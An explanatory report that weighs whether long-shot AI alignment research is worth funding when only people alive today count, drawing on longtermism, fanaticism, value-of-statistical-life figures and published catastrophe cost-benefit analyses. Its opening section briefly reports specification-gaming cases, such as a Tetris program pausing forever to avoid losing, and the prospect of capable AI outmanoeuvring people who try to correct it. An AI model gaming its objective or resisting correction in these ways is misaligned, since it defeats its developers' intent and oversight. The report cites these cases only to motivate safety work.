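# Whether speculative alignment research pays off when only people alive today count

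## What does it mean to justify alignment research by people alive today?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than people. Much of it gradually improves systems already in use. Some of it is speculative, meaning that even its supporters expect it to fail but pursue it because success would remove much of the danger from advanced AI. Its defenders often point to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Critics reply that a large enough future can justify any project, however hopeless. Neither argument settles whether the research would be worth its cost if only people alive today counted.

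Suppose a small team asks a funder for $10 million to develop a mathematical theory that would let engineers check whether a very capable AI system will keep doing what its developers intended. The researchers admit that they will probably fail. But if they succeed and AI developers use the theory, it might help prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone. The funder would rather not base her decision on people who may be born in the year 3000, so she wants to know whether the chance of saving people alive today is worth $10 million.

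### Alignment research and its long shots

Alignment is difficult partly because nobody knows how to write down exactly what people want. Developers typically train a system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score higher, but a system can score well in ways they didn't intend. Shulman and Thornley (2024) give several examples in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* One Tetris-playing program paused the game forever so that it could not lose. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the model still ran to the right, because it had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training.

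Mistakes like these do little harm in a video game. They are more worrying in systems that can outmanoeuvre the people trying to correct them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) compare this situation to a chess game between a novice and a grandmaster, because the more intelligent side usually wins when interests conflict.

A long-shot alignment agenda is a research programme that even its supporters expect will probably fail, but that would remove much of the risk if it worked. Most alignment work is not a long shot. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual map of the field, roughly estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on improving models by adjusting their outputs, and most of the industry funds this work.

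Agent foundations is the clearest example. Its researchers try to give precise mathematical accounts of ideas such as agency, decision-making and concepts, hoping these will help align systems far more intelligent than people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, made this its focus in 2013, moved towards engineering-heavy research in 2017, and has since prioritised policy and communications (MIRI, 2024). In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute called it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. One commenter on the update disagreed, guessing that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, many of them with similar assumptions, so the lack of success so far was weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. That seems fair, though it gives no positive reason to expect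 success.

A different group of researchers wants mathematical guarantees about AI behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a design with three parts: a model of how the system affects the world, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system's effects stay acceptable, or a bound on the probability that they don't. To guarantee that a system never harms anyone, for instance, researchers would need formal definitions of harm and causation, and a model good enough to predict which actions lead to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues think the approach could plausibly work, so they might well object to the label "long shot". But the task is very large for a frontier system acting in the open world, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current methods cannot give strong assurance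 about how such systems behave.

Real funders face bets of roughly this size. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned to award £18 million to a non-profit for machine-learning work towards AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. It later cancelled that part of the programme, a decision it calls a strategic pivot on its *Safeguarded AI* page. By May 2026 ARIA had narrowed the programme to mathematical assurance tools and their use in cybersecurity. The change of plan is weak evidence about whether the original research would have succeeded.

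The learning-theoretic agenda is even further from practice. Its proponents want a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both humans and AI systems and specifies what it means for one agent to be aligned with another.

### Eight billion lives, or a great many more

One argument for funding alignment research is that an AI catastrophe could kill the roughly 8 billion people alive now. A different argument is based on the value of everyone who might live later if the catastrophe does not happen.

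The second argument comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In its strong form, longtermism holds that this is the overriding priority. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend this strong form in *The case for strong longtermism*, and their case depends on how many people the future might hold. Their main estimate is at least 10<sup>24</sup> future lives in expectation, which allows for the possibility that humanity settles other planets or that conscious digital minds exist. For readers who find this too speculative, they also give a "restricted" estimate of 10<sup>14</sup>, which roughly assumes that 10 billion people live in each century for a million years and nobody ever leaves Earth. Even that is 12,500 times the number of people alive today.

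To see what these numbers do to the funder's decision, we need the notion of expected value: the average of the values an option might produce, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand people saves one life in expectation. For research on catastrophic risk, the relevant probability is a difference. The project is not humanity's only hope, and disaster is not certain without it; there is some chance of catastrophe if the funder says no and, with luck, a slightly smaller chance if she says yes. A *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* makes the same point about efforts to reduce existential risk in general. If everyone would die in the catastrophe, then

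expected lives saved = (risk without the project − risk with it) × (number of lives at stake).

With 8 billion lives at stake, a project that cuts the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in a hundred million, saves 80 people in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that the same cut is worth a million lives on their restricted estimate and 10<sup>16</sup> lives on their main one. The research, its cost and its odds are the same in all three cases, which differ only in who counts.

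The two arguments also concern somewhat different kinds of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, as extinction would. Many events would be both, but some would be only one. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000. Humanity would probably recover from most such wars, though billions of people would die in them. Conversely, a dictator who used advanced AI to keep a regime in power forever might destroy humanity's potential without killing 5 billion people.

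Counting only people alive today affects which projects look good. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges in which a small group could survive a disaster and then rebuild civilisation. A refuge might do a great deal for the long-run future but would save almost nobody alive today. Successful alignment research would protect present people and their possible descendants by the same route, so it makes sense to ask whether the benefits to present people are enough to justify it.

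### Fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* uses a choice between two charities to introduce a precise version of the critics' complaint about vast futures. A donor has $2,000. She can give it to a charity that distributes bednets, where (we stipulate) it will certainly prevent one death from malaria. Or she can fund speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny probability, perhaps 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, that the research will succeed only because of her donation, and that its success will allow infinitely many blissful lives. If she ranks her options by expected value and adds up the value of all those lives, she must fund the positronium research and let someone die of malaria, even though her donation will almost certainly achieve nothing.

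This kind of result does not require infinities. Fanaticism is the view that for every probability ε greater than zero and every finite good v, there is some finite prize V such that a gamble offering V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

The expected value of the gamble is ε × V, which is greater than v whenever V is greater than v/ε. So anyone who ranks options by expected value, and who thinks there is no upper limit to how valuable an outcome can be, has to accept fanaticism. A series of trades that each look reasonable can also lead to fanaticism. The guest essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a person who repeatedly accepts ten times as many years of happy life in return for a 0.1% lower chance of getting them. After about 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of getting anything, and will almost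 certainly die soon.

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the ways of avoiding it have even worse implications, but most people who bring it up mean it as an objection. Under the definition, someone first names the probability and the sure good, and then we look for a prize big enough to make the gamble better. So a funder who takes a long shot at one particular prize has not agreed that every long shot would be worth taking for a big enough prize. A project that will "probably fail" is also different from a gamble at 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. Whether the worry even arises when the prize is limited to people alive now needs a separate argument.

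### Who counts

Present-generation stakes are the lives and welfare of people alive now. They include the eighty or so years that a baby born this morning may have ahead of her, but exclude everyone not yet born, even a child born next year who is nine when the catastrophe comes.

The later a catastrophe comes, the fewer people alive today will remain to be saved, because some will die of other causes first. Shulman and Thornley project that 6.45% of Americans alive today will die of other causes over the next decade. At current lifespans, a catastrophe in 2150 would kill almost no one alive today. The interests of people alive today therefore provide very little justification for a research agenda that helps only against distant dangers, however good the research is.

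A national government may narrow the count further, to its own citizens. The United States has about 330 million people, or roughly 4% of the world's population. A theory that prevented an AI catastrophe would save the other 96% too, but an American agency that counts only Americans would leave them out of the project's benefits. Such agencies value small reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what citizens will pay for those reductions. A philanthropist has no particular reason to exclude people in other countries and can count all 8 billion.

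Many people alive today care whether humanity has a future and would pay something to protect it. This willingness to pay is a borderline case. Shulman and Thornley would let governments include it, since it belongs to present citizens. The strict version of the test excludes it, because including it would indirectly bring back concern for future generations.

Someone can apply this test and still value future people. If future lives are good on balance, a project that passes without counting them would only look better with them included. The test also has a political motivation. Shulman and Thornley point out that many people do not think it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. They add that a government that did see it that way would have to demand extreme sacrifices from its present citizens for tiny reductions in existential risk, and would soon lose their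 support.

### Three claims about what pays

When people say that AI safety research is justified by the lives of people alive today, they might mean any of these:

- AI safety work as a whole is worth what it costs.
- A given long-shot agenda is worth what it costs.
- That agenda is a better use of the money than the alternatives.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. Shulman and Thornley's analysis, for instance, covers a whole suite of measures, including vaccine development, laboratory safety, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens and steps to prevent nuclear war. They project that the suite would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, of which AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion. The funder's $10 million is a thousandth of that AI share. Even if the suite turned out to be an excellent buy, it could contain some terrible projects.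 (The reverse is possible too: a field could waste most of its money and still contain one agenda well worth paying for.)

Projects also overlap, so a funder should value each one by its counterfactual effect, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with invented numbers for engineered pathogens. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an outbreak and a 10% chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research practices would halve the chance of an outbreak, cutting the total risk by half a percentage point. Better detection would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. On its own, it would also cut the total risk by half a point, but if safer practices were already in place, it would cut the risk by only a quarter of a point. In the same way, a new theory of agents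 is worth less if ordinary engineering would prevent most of the danger anyway.

The justification also depends on what else the money could do. Greaves and MacAskill use a figure of about $4,000 per life saved by distributing bednets, at which rate $10 million would save some 2,500 people. The money could also go to less speculative alignment research, or to policy. Someone can think an agenda is worth having and still decline to pay for it. In a comment under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), someone at MIRI wrote that its leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting the work, though the commenter personally considered its existence net-positive. A government that funds everything whose benefits exceed its costs needs to know only whether the agenda meets that test, but a philanthropist with a fixed $10 million also has to compare it with alternatives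 such as bednets.

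## How do governments value a small cut in the risk of death?

To decide whether a safety project is worth its cost, a government has to compare the deaths avoided with the money spent. Most governments do this by estimating how much people would pay to make their own deaths slightly less likely. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life among them. That amount is the group's value of a statistical life (VSL).

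For one person, the VSL is the payment divided by the cut in risk. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk also has a VSL of $10 million, an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation*. The agency warns readers not to take this figure as what someone would pay to escape certain death. It has proposed dropping the name "value of a statistical life" because it reminds people of a mugger demanding their money or their life. The replacement would be a price per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million equals $10 per micro-risk.

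### Wages and surveys

Small cuts in the risk of death have no market price, so economists have to infer one. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, as Shulman and Thornley note, while European agencies tend to rely on surveys.

In a wage study, economists compare jobs that differ in danger but are otherwise as similar as possible. If roofers face an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and earn $1,400 more than similar workers on the ground (invented numbers), their VSL is $14 million. But roofing is also hot and tiring, and some of the extra pay may be for that. Workers may also misjudge the danger, and then their wages reflect the risk they imagine. And the people who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs, so the extra pay they accept may be too low for everyone else.

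Surveys can cover any risk and any kind of person, but respondents don't actually have to pay. They also struggle with small probabilities. If someone offers $500 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk and $600 to remove one twice as large, her first answer implies a VSL of $5 million and her second implies $3 million.

The VSL is harder to apply to long-shot research, because studies usually cover risk cuts of around 1 in 10,000, whereas a single research project might cut everyone's risk by 1 in 100 million. At a VSL of $10 million, that cut is worth ten cents to each person, which is too little for any wage study or survey to detect. Anyone who applies the VSL here is therefore assuming that the price keeps falling in proportion to the risk. I think this assumption can be defended on grounds of consistency, although that isn't evidence of what people actually do. Ten thousand such projects would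 together remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, and a person who would pay $1,000 for all of them but nothing for any single one would turn down each project and end up without something she wanted.

### The official figures

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $11.8 million for 2021 and $9.1 million for 2012. The method has stayed the same since 2013, so the increases come from inflation and rising incomes.

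The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses nearly the same number. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for each death avoided in 2026, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million. The department started from a review of published studies whose midpoint was $9 million in 2013, then adjusted for inflation and real income. It assumes that the VSL rises with earnings, by about 1.1% a year, which takes the central value to $15.6 million by 2035.

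The EPA recommends valuing a statistical life at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis, whatever the age or income of the people at risk. Lubin, in *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*, reports the updated figure as around $11.7 million. The EPA's value draws on 26 studies, 21 of them wage studies. American agencies roughly agree on the middle of the range, partly because they rely on the same literature. The threefold gap between the low and high HHS values is a better guide to the uncertainty than this agreement.

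British values are much lower than American ones. The UK Treasury's Green Book, the manual British officials use to appraise public spending, calls the same idea the "value of a prevented fatality" and sets it at roughly £2 million, based on surveys. A project could therefore fail the British test and pass the American one even if both governments agreed on how many lives it would save.

### Life-years and QALYs

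The VSL puts the same price on saving a 20-year-old and a 90-year-old. Analysts who think this is a mistake can value years of life instead. HHS takes a 40-year-old, roughly the average age in its VSL studies, who can expect to live another 40.7 years. It discounts the later years at 3% a year, which leaves the equivalent of 23.1 years today, and divides:

$14.1 million ÷ 23.1 ≈ $611,000 per life-year.

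Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026) reports new wage-based estimates by the economist W. Kip Viscusi of $600,000 to $800,000 at the same discount rate.

A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is one year of life in full health, so a year with a serious illness counts as less than one. The same 40-year-old has 19.5 discounted QALYs left, so each is worth about $726,000. HHS's *Updating Value per Statistical Life Estimates* (2021) recommends using a constant value per QALY as a check on the main result when a regulation mostly affects the very young or the very old. Preventing a catastrophe that would kill people of every age is not such a case. According to Shulman and Thornley's life tables, it would save the average American a little over 40 years of life, about what the HHS calculation already assumes.

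The choice of threshold matters far more. American researchers often cite $50,000 per QALY as the most that a medical treatment should cost. At that rate, saving the 40-year-old is worth about $1 million, a fourteenth of the VSL. Shulman and Thornley point out that the $50,000 figure has no particular justification and has not kept up with inflation or incomes since the mid-1990s. Updating it would give more than $100,000, which still values her life at only about $2 million. They similarly criticize the £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY long used by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which judges whether treatments are worth buying for the health service. The 2022 edition of the Green Book valued a QALY at £70,000.

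These figures differ partly because they measure different things. A health service with a fixed budget has to consider what else it could buy for its patients, whereas the VSL measures how much of their own money people would give up for a small cut in their risk of death. A funder with $10 million to spend is in some ways more like the health service.

### Deaths that would come later

Agencies also discount, giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. They do so because money a government does not spend now can earn a return and save more lives later, and because people prefer to have good things sooner. Under current American rules, analysts use two rates. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* describes 3% as the rate at which society trades present against future consumption, and 7% as the average pre-tax return on private capital.

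HHS's VSL for 2035 is $15.6 million, so averting a death that year is worth $12 million in 2026 at a 3% discount rate and $8.5 million at 7%. The choice of rate matters much more over fifty years, when a benefit of $14.1 million shrinks to $3.2 million at 3% and to less than $0.5 million at 7%. For someone who counts only people alive today, discounting is a second reason to give a distant catastrophe little weight, the first being that fewer of those people will still be alive when it happens.

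The British discount rate has a different basis. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, splits the standard 3.5% into 1.5% for impatience and 2% for economic growth, the latter on the grounds that an extra pound is worth less to richer people. For risks to life and health, the Green Book uses only the 1.5%, because people's health doesn't become less valuable to them as they get richer.

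### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The general American rules for this kind of analysis are in Circular A-4, a guidance document from the White House budget office. The Biden administration revised it in November 2023, setting a discount rate of 2% and explaining when agencies could consider a regulation's effects on the rest of the world (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*). On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke that version and bring back the one from 2003 (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). Cordes, who reviewed the draft of the 2023 revision for the budget office, confirms the return to the 2003 text, which HHS cites in its values for 2026.

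The 2003 circular sets no official VSL. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, it cites academic estimates of $1 million to $10 million and lets agencies choose. Agencies are not supposed to vary the VSL by age, but they can report life-years alongside it. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew the VSL guidance it had published less than two years earlier and returned to its previous method. It cited weak evidence and the appearance that it was inflating benefits to support the rules it wanted.

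In January 2026, when it issued a rule on emissions from gas turbines, the EPA announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), from the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, quotes the agency's argument that its previous estimates had given the public "false precision and confidence". Critics accused the agency of valuing human life at zero. Lee Zeldin, who runs the EPA, replied that it would still consider lives saved when it set pollution limits, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*. But the agency's analysis of the turbine rule does not include any health benefits.

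Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method more than forty years ago, told reporters that the change was unprecedented. He added that air regulations account for most of the mortality benefits of recent EPA rules (Carrier Management, 2026). The exception is therefore large, but the EPA still recommends a VSL of $7.4 million on its guidance page, which it last updated two weeks after the announcement.

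The agency could do this because the practice has little basis in statute. Presidents since Carter and Reagan have required cost-benefit analysis by executive order, but Congress wrote the Clean Air Act so that the EPA sets pollution limits without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of health (Mondaq, *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math*, 2026). Courts expect agencies to consider both costs and benefits, but Jeff Holmstead, who led the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that no enforceable rule specifies how (interview summarised by his law firm, Bracewell, 2026).

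A research grant is not a regulation, so none of this would oblige an agency to run the test on alignment research, or to fund research that passes. The VSL is still a useful benchmark because it is the amount the government has been willing to make other people spend to save a life. The EPA's stated reason is also a problem for extending the method to AI. Researchers have decades of data on air pollution and death, and if their estimates are too uncertain to convert into dollars, so is any estimate of how much a new theory of agents would cut the risk of catastrophe. I think a better response to uncertainty is to publish a wide range, as HHS does for the VSL, because leaving the benefit blank while putting a dollar figure on the cost makes it easy to treat the benefit as zero.

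### Whose lives count

Under the 2003 circular, analysts focus on benefits and costs to "citizens and residents of the United States" and report effects abroad separately. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compares this wording with the 2023 draft, which would have included effects on noncitizens living abroad. The older text is back in force, so an American agency's main calculation leaves out everyone other than citizens and residents.

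As a compromise, Cordes suggests that an agency could report the full foreign benefit as an upper bound, along with a smaller figure that reflects what its own citizens would pay for it. The method depends on what Americans would pay, and research suggests they would pay something to benefit people in other countries, though less than for the same benefit at home.

A philanthropist who counts all 8 billion people has to decide which VSL to use for them. People in poorer countries will pay less for the same cut in risk because they have less money. *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari 2023, slides) puts the income elasticity of the VSL at between 0.5 and 1, so a 10% higher income goes with a VSL 5% to 10% higher. World output per person is about a sixth of the American level, so the VSL for an average person would be about $2.3 million with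 an elasticity of 1 and nearly $6 million with an elasticity of 0.5. Because these numbers only predict what people would pay, they are no reason to think that a death in Malawi matters less than one in Ohio, and a philanthropist can reasonably use one value for everybody.

### Can the VSL price a risk to everyone?

At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $11.8 million, saving all 330 million Americans would be worth about $3.9 quadrillion, more than 100 times what the United States produces in a year. Nobody could pay that much, but that alone does not make the VSL meaningless for a catastrophe.

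The multiplication is wrong because the VSL is the price of only the next small cut in risk. A person facing certain death couldn't keep paying that price until she was certain to survive, because she would run out of money first. Lashkari writes the VSL as u/u′, where u is how much better it is for her to be alive with her present resources than to be dead, and u′ is how much one more dollar is worth to her. As she spends, each remaining dollar becomes worth more to her, and the price she is willing to pay falls.

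A simple model shows when this matters. Suppose a woman has $3 million to spend over the rest of her life and a VSL of $11.8 million. Money is no use to her after death, and her well-being rises with a fixed power of her resources, chosen to match that VSL. Then the most she would pay to remove a risk of size r is

$3 million × (1 − (1 − r)<sup>3.93</sup>),

where 3.93 is her VSL divided by her resources. The model is only an illustration, and other assumptions would give somewhat different numbers.

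| Risk removed | Price per person at the VSL | What she would pay in the model | US total at the VSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $11.80 | $11.80 | $3.9 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,180 | $1,180 | $389 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $11,800 | $11,783 | $3.9 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $118,000 | $116,000 | $39 trillion |
| 1 in 10 | $1.18 million | $1.02 million | $389 trillion |
| Certain death | $11.8 million | $3 million | $3.9 quadrillion |

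For a one-in-a-million risk, the two prices are the same to the cent. They are still close at 1 in 100, although the national total is then more than a year's output, and few people could find $116,000 at short notice. For certain death, the VSL is almost four times everything she has. EPA regulations typically cut a person's risk by up to 1 in 1,000 a year, so it is sensible to be careful when applying the VSL to larger cuts.

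The calculation is the same when the risk is shared. If a project cuts everyone's risk by one in a million, that cut is worth $11.80 to each American. Together, that is $3.9 billion, or 330 lives in expectation at $11.8 million each. The country could easily pay this, since it is about 0.01% of a year's output. So the absurd total for completely removing a large risk is a good reason not to use the VSL in that case, but it isn't a reason to avoid the VSL for a $10 million research project that would, at best, cut the risk very slightly.

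People will pay slightly more for a given cut in risk when the remaining risk is larger, because money is less useful to someone who may well die anyway. In the simple model, a person with a 10% chance of dying in the catastrophe would pay about 11% more than someone who was otherwise safe.

### When the deaths come all at once

Each American faces the same risk from 330 scattered deaths as from a one-in-a-million chance that all 330 million Americans die together, so the VSL calculation is the same in both cases. Many people feel that the second case is worse. Economists call this catastrophe aversion, and a government that shared it would pay extra to prevent mass deaths.

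The feeling that many deaths at once are especially bad conflicts with the feeling that risks should be spread evenly. Suppose that Ann is certain to die and Bob is certain to live. It seems fairer to give each of them an independent 50% chance of dying, but then there is a 25% chance that both die, instead of exactly one. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that anyone who prefers to spread risks evenly has to accept a greater chance of many deaths at once. This makes it hard to justify a large catastrophe premium on principle.

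There are more practical reasons for using a value above the VSL. Most people care about others, and the EPA notes that people often say they would pay more for a measure that protects others too. Adding this amount to the VSL could overstate the benefit, though, because someone who cares about her neighbour's welfare should also care about the taxes her neighbour pays for the measure. How people die may also matter. The EPA has found evidence that people pay more to avoid cancer than to avoid a fatal accident, and Shulman and Thornley suggest that the same applies to nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. Any survivors of a catastrophe would also lose much of the economy they depended on.

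The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck combine some of these losses in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2021). They use the VSL to convert a large loss of life into an equally bad fall in consumption, then calculate how much society would give up to avoid it. For major pandemics, they put this at 10% or more of annual consumption. Part of that comes from the risk of an economic slump, so counting economic losses as well as deaths raises the value of prevention.

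Their earlier paper, *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), shows how the value can also fall. Suppose that society faces five catastrophes and would give up a quarter of its consumption to prevent any one of them. Paying that much for all five would take more than it consumes, and paying to prevent the first leaves less for the others. Martin and Pindyck conclude that society should sometimes let a threat stand even though preventing it would pass a cost-benefit test on its own. The effect depends on how much prevention costs. A $10 million grant makes almost no difference to a country's wealth, so an agency can value the reduction in risk at the ordinary VSL. A programme that took several percent of national income would have to compete for money with efforts to prevent every other disaster.

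## What did the main cost-benefit analyses of catastrophe prevention find?

The best-known cost-benefit analyses of catastrophe prevention conclude that governments should spend more on it. Several reach that conclusion partly by counting people who have not been born. Shulman and Thornley also do the calculation without those people, and still find that a $400 billion package of measures would be worth its cost to Americans alive today. But on their most cautious assumptions, the benefits exceed the cost by less than a third, and AI safety makes up only about 3% of the package.

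### Asteroids, plagues and future people

Richard Posner, an American judge, published one of the first cost-benefit analyses of catastrophe prevention in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). He reverses the usual test by dividing what a government spends each year to prevent a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the annual probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability is much higher, he concludes that the government should spend more.

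Reason magazine reports an example from one of Posner's talks, in which a bioterrorist plague kills 100 million Americans. Posner put the loss at $1 quadrillion, based on $7 million per death plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to avoid such an attack, which would equal the expected annual loss only if the chance of an attack were 1 in 500,000 per year. The example counts only the people the plague would kill.

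Posner treats asteroids less consistently. According to Parson's 2007 review, *The Big One*, he valued the loss from a strike that ends humanity at $600 trillion, which is 6 billion deaths at $50,000 each, doubled to account for future lives. For a smaller asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people, he left out future lives and used $2 million per death. As a result, the case for spending is stronger for the smaller asteroid. The $4 million then spent each year on asteroids would match the expected loss if the annual chance of such a strike were about 1 in 800 million, but the estimated chance is much higher, at 1 in 250,000.

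Posner used a VSL of $50,000 for the larger asteroid because he thought the VSL should fall a hundredfold for risks below one in a million. If he were right, a long-shot research project that cut everyone's risk by 1 in 100 million would be worth a tenth of a cent to each American instead of ten cents. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons persuasive, and notes that in consistent models of how people value risk, the price per unit of risk levels off once the risk falls below about 1 in 1,000.

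Parson also objects that the method compares total spending with total risk, when what matters is how much risk the next dollar removes. If nothing can reduce the chance of a disaster, the right amount to spend on preventing it is zero, however terrible it would be. For the same reason, a high risk of AI catastrophe does not by itself show that alignment research is worth funding.

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level asteroid strikes, counting all the people who might live afterwards. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, report his result as about $2.50 per life-year. They also use his assumption that without the disaster, 10 billion people would be alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years, which puts 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> life-years at stake.

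Very little of this benefit goes to people already alive. A forum post called *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* roughly estimates that the 7.6 billion people alive have an average of 32.5 years left each, or 247 billion life-years in total. Replacing Matheny's number with this one raises the cost about 65,000-fold, to roughly $160,000 per life-year, by a crude calculation made for this report. That is still below the $611,000 per life-year implied by the US health department's value of a statistical life (VSL). But it is above the $100,000 limit that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use for health care in rich countries, whereas the cost based on Matheny's number was about 1/40,000 of that limit.

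Shulman and Thornley criticise Matheny for calculating a project's cost-effectiveness with future generations included and then comparing it with thresholds from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They say longtermists should not do this, because most citizens would not accept the resulting spending.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie ran their numbers both ways. They estimated that it would cost about $250 billion to bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keep them there for a century. They assumed that this would cut the risk of extinction from biological weapons by 1%, a low figure because an attacker would probably design such a weapon to overcome medical countermeasures. The cost per life-year is then

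cost ÷ (expected number of catastrophes × life-years lost in each × proportion of the risk removed).

They used three different estimates of the risk, first giving future people full weight and then discounting future costs and benefits.

| Source of the risk estimate | Future people at full weight | 1% discount rate | 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference | $0.13 to $5 | $770 to $30,000 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
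| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | $31 to $1,600 | $190,000 to $9.7 million | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Trends in past wars and terrorist attacks | $18 to $50 | $110,000 to $310,000 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

If future people count fully, the programme looks very cost-effective on every estimate of the risk. With discounting, its cost falls below the $100,000 limit only on the survey estimate, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves call subjective and unreliable. Once distant generations no longer count, deciding whether the programme is worth its cost therefore requires knowing roughly how large the risk is, which hardly mattered when they counted fully.

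Discounted totals also include people who are not yet born. At a 1% rate, a constant population of 10 billion contributes about a trillion life-years, roughly four times the 247 billion that the forum post gives to everyone alive today. With the post's figure, the survey estimate implies a cost of between $5,000 and $200,000 per life-year. Even this range understates the cost, because it assumes the catastrophe comes before any of these people have died of something else.

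### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates from Toby Ord. Over the next hundred years, Ord gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant.

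They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they expect the world population to stay under 9 billion until 2035. If a catastrophe happens, an American's chance of dying in it is therefore at least 5 in 9. This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley treat all of Ord's AI figure as a risk of mass death. This overstates that risk, because the figure covers every way that AI might destroy humanity's potential, including a permanent dictatorship that most people survive. Their pandemic figure understates the risk, because it leaves out engineered pandemics that kill 5 billion people but from which humanity eventually recovers. Neither error directly affects the value of the package, which depends on how much risk the package removes and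 not on the initial level of risk.

The itemised cost of the package is $319.6 billion over ten years, rounded up to $400 billion. About 94% of the itemised total is for pandemic measures. These are $176.4 billion for pandemic preparedness, based on a Biden administration budget request extended from five years to ten; $122.4 billion for a network to monitor American waterways and wastewater for new pathogens; and $0.8 billion to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. The rest is up to $10 billion for reducing the risk of nuclear war and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

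In return, they expect the package to cut the risk of global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. Multiplying that by 5/9 and by 330 million Americans, with a little rounding down, gives 181,500 American lives saved in expectation. The rest of the calculation is short:

181,500 lives × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> = $646 billion

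The $7 million is the low end of the Department of Transportation's 2021 range for the value of a statistical life. The second line discounts the benefit at 7% a year for ten years, as if the government paid for everything today and got all the protection at the end of the decade. Both choices lower the package's estimated benefit, but it still exceeds the cost by $246 billion.

Some of the Americans the spending would protect in 2035 have not been born yet. Shulman and Thornley use population projections and life expectancies to calculate that about 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025. Their share of the benefit is about $517 billion, or $1.29 for every dollar spent.

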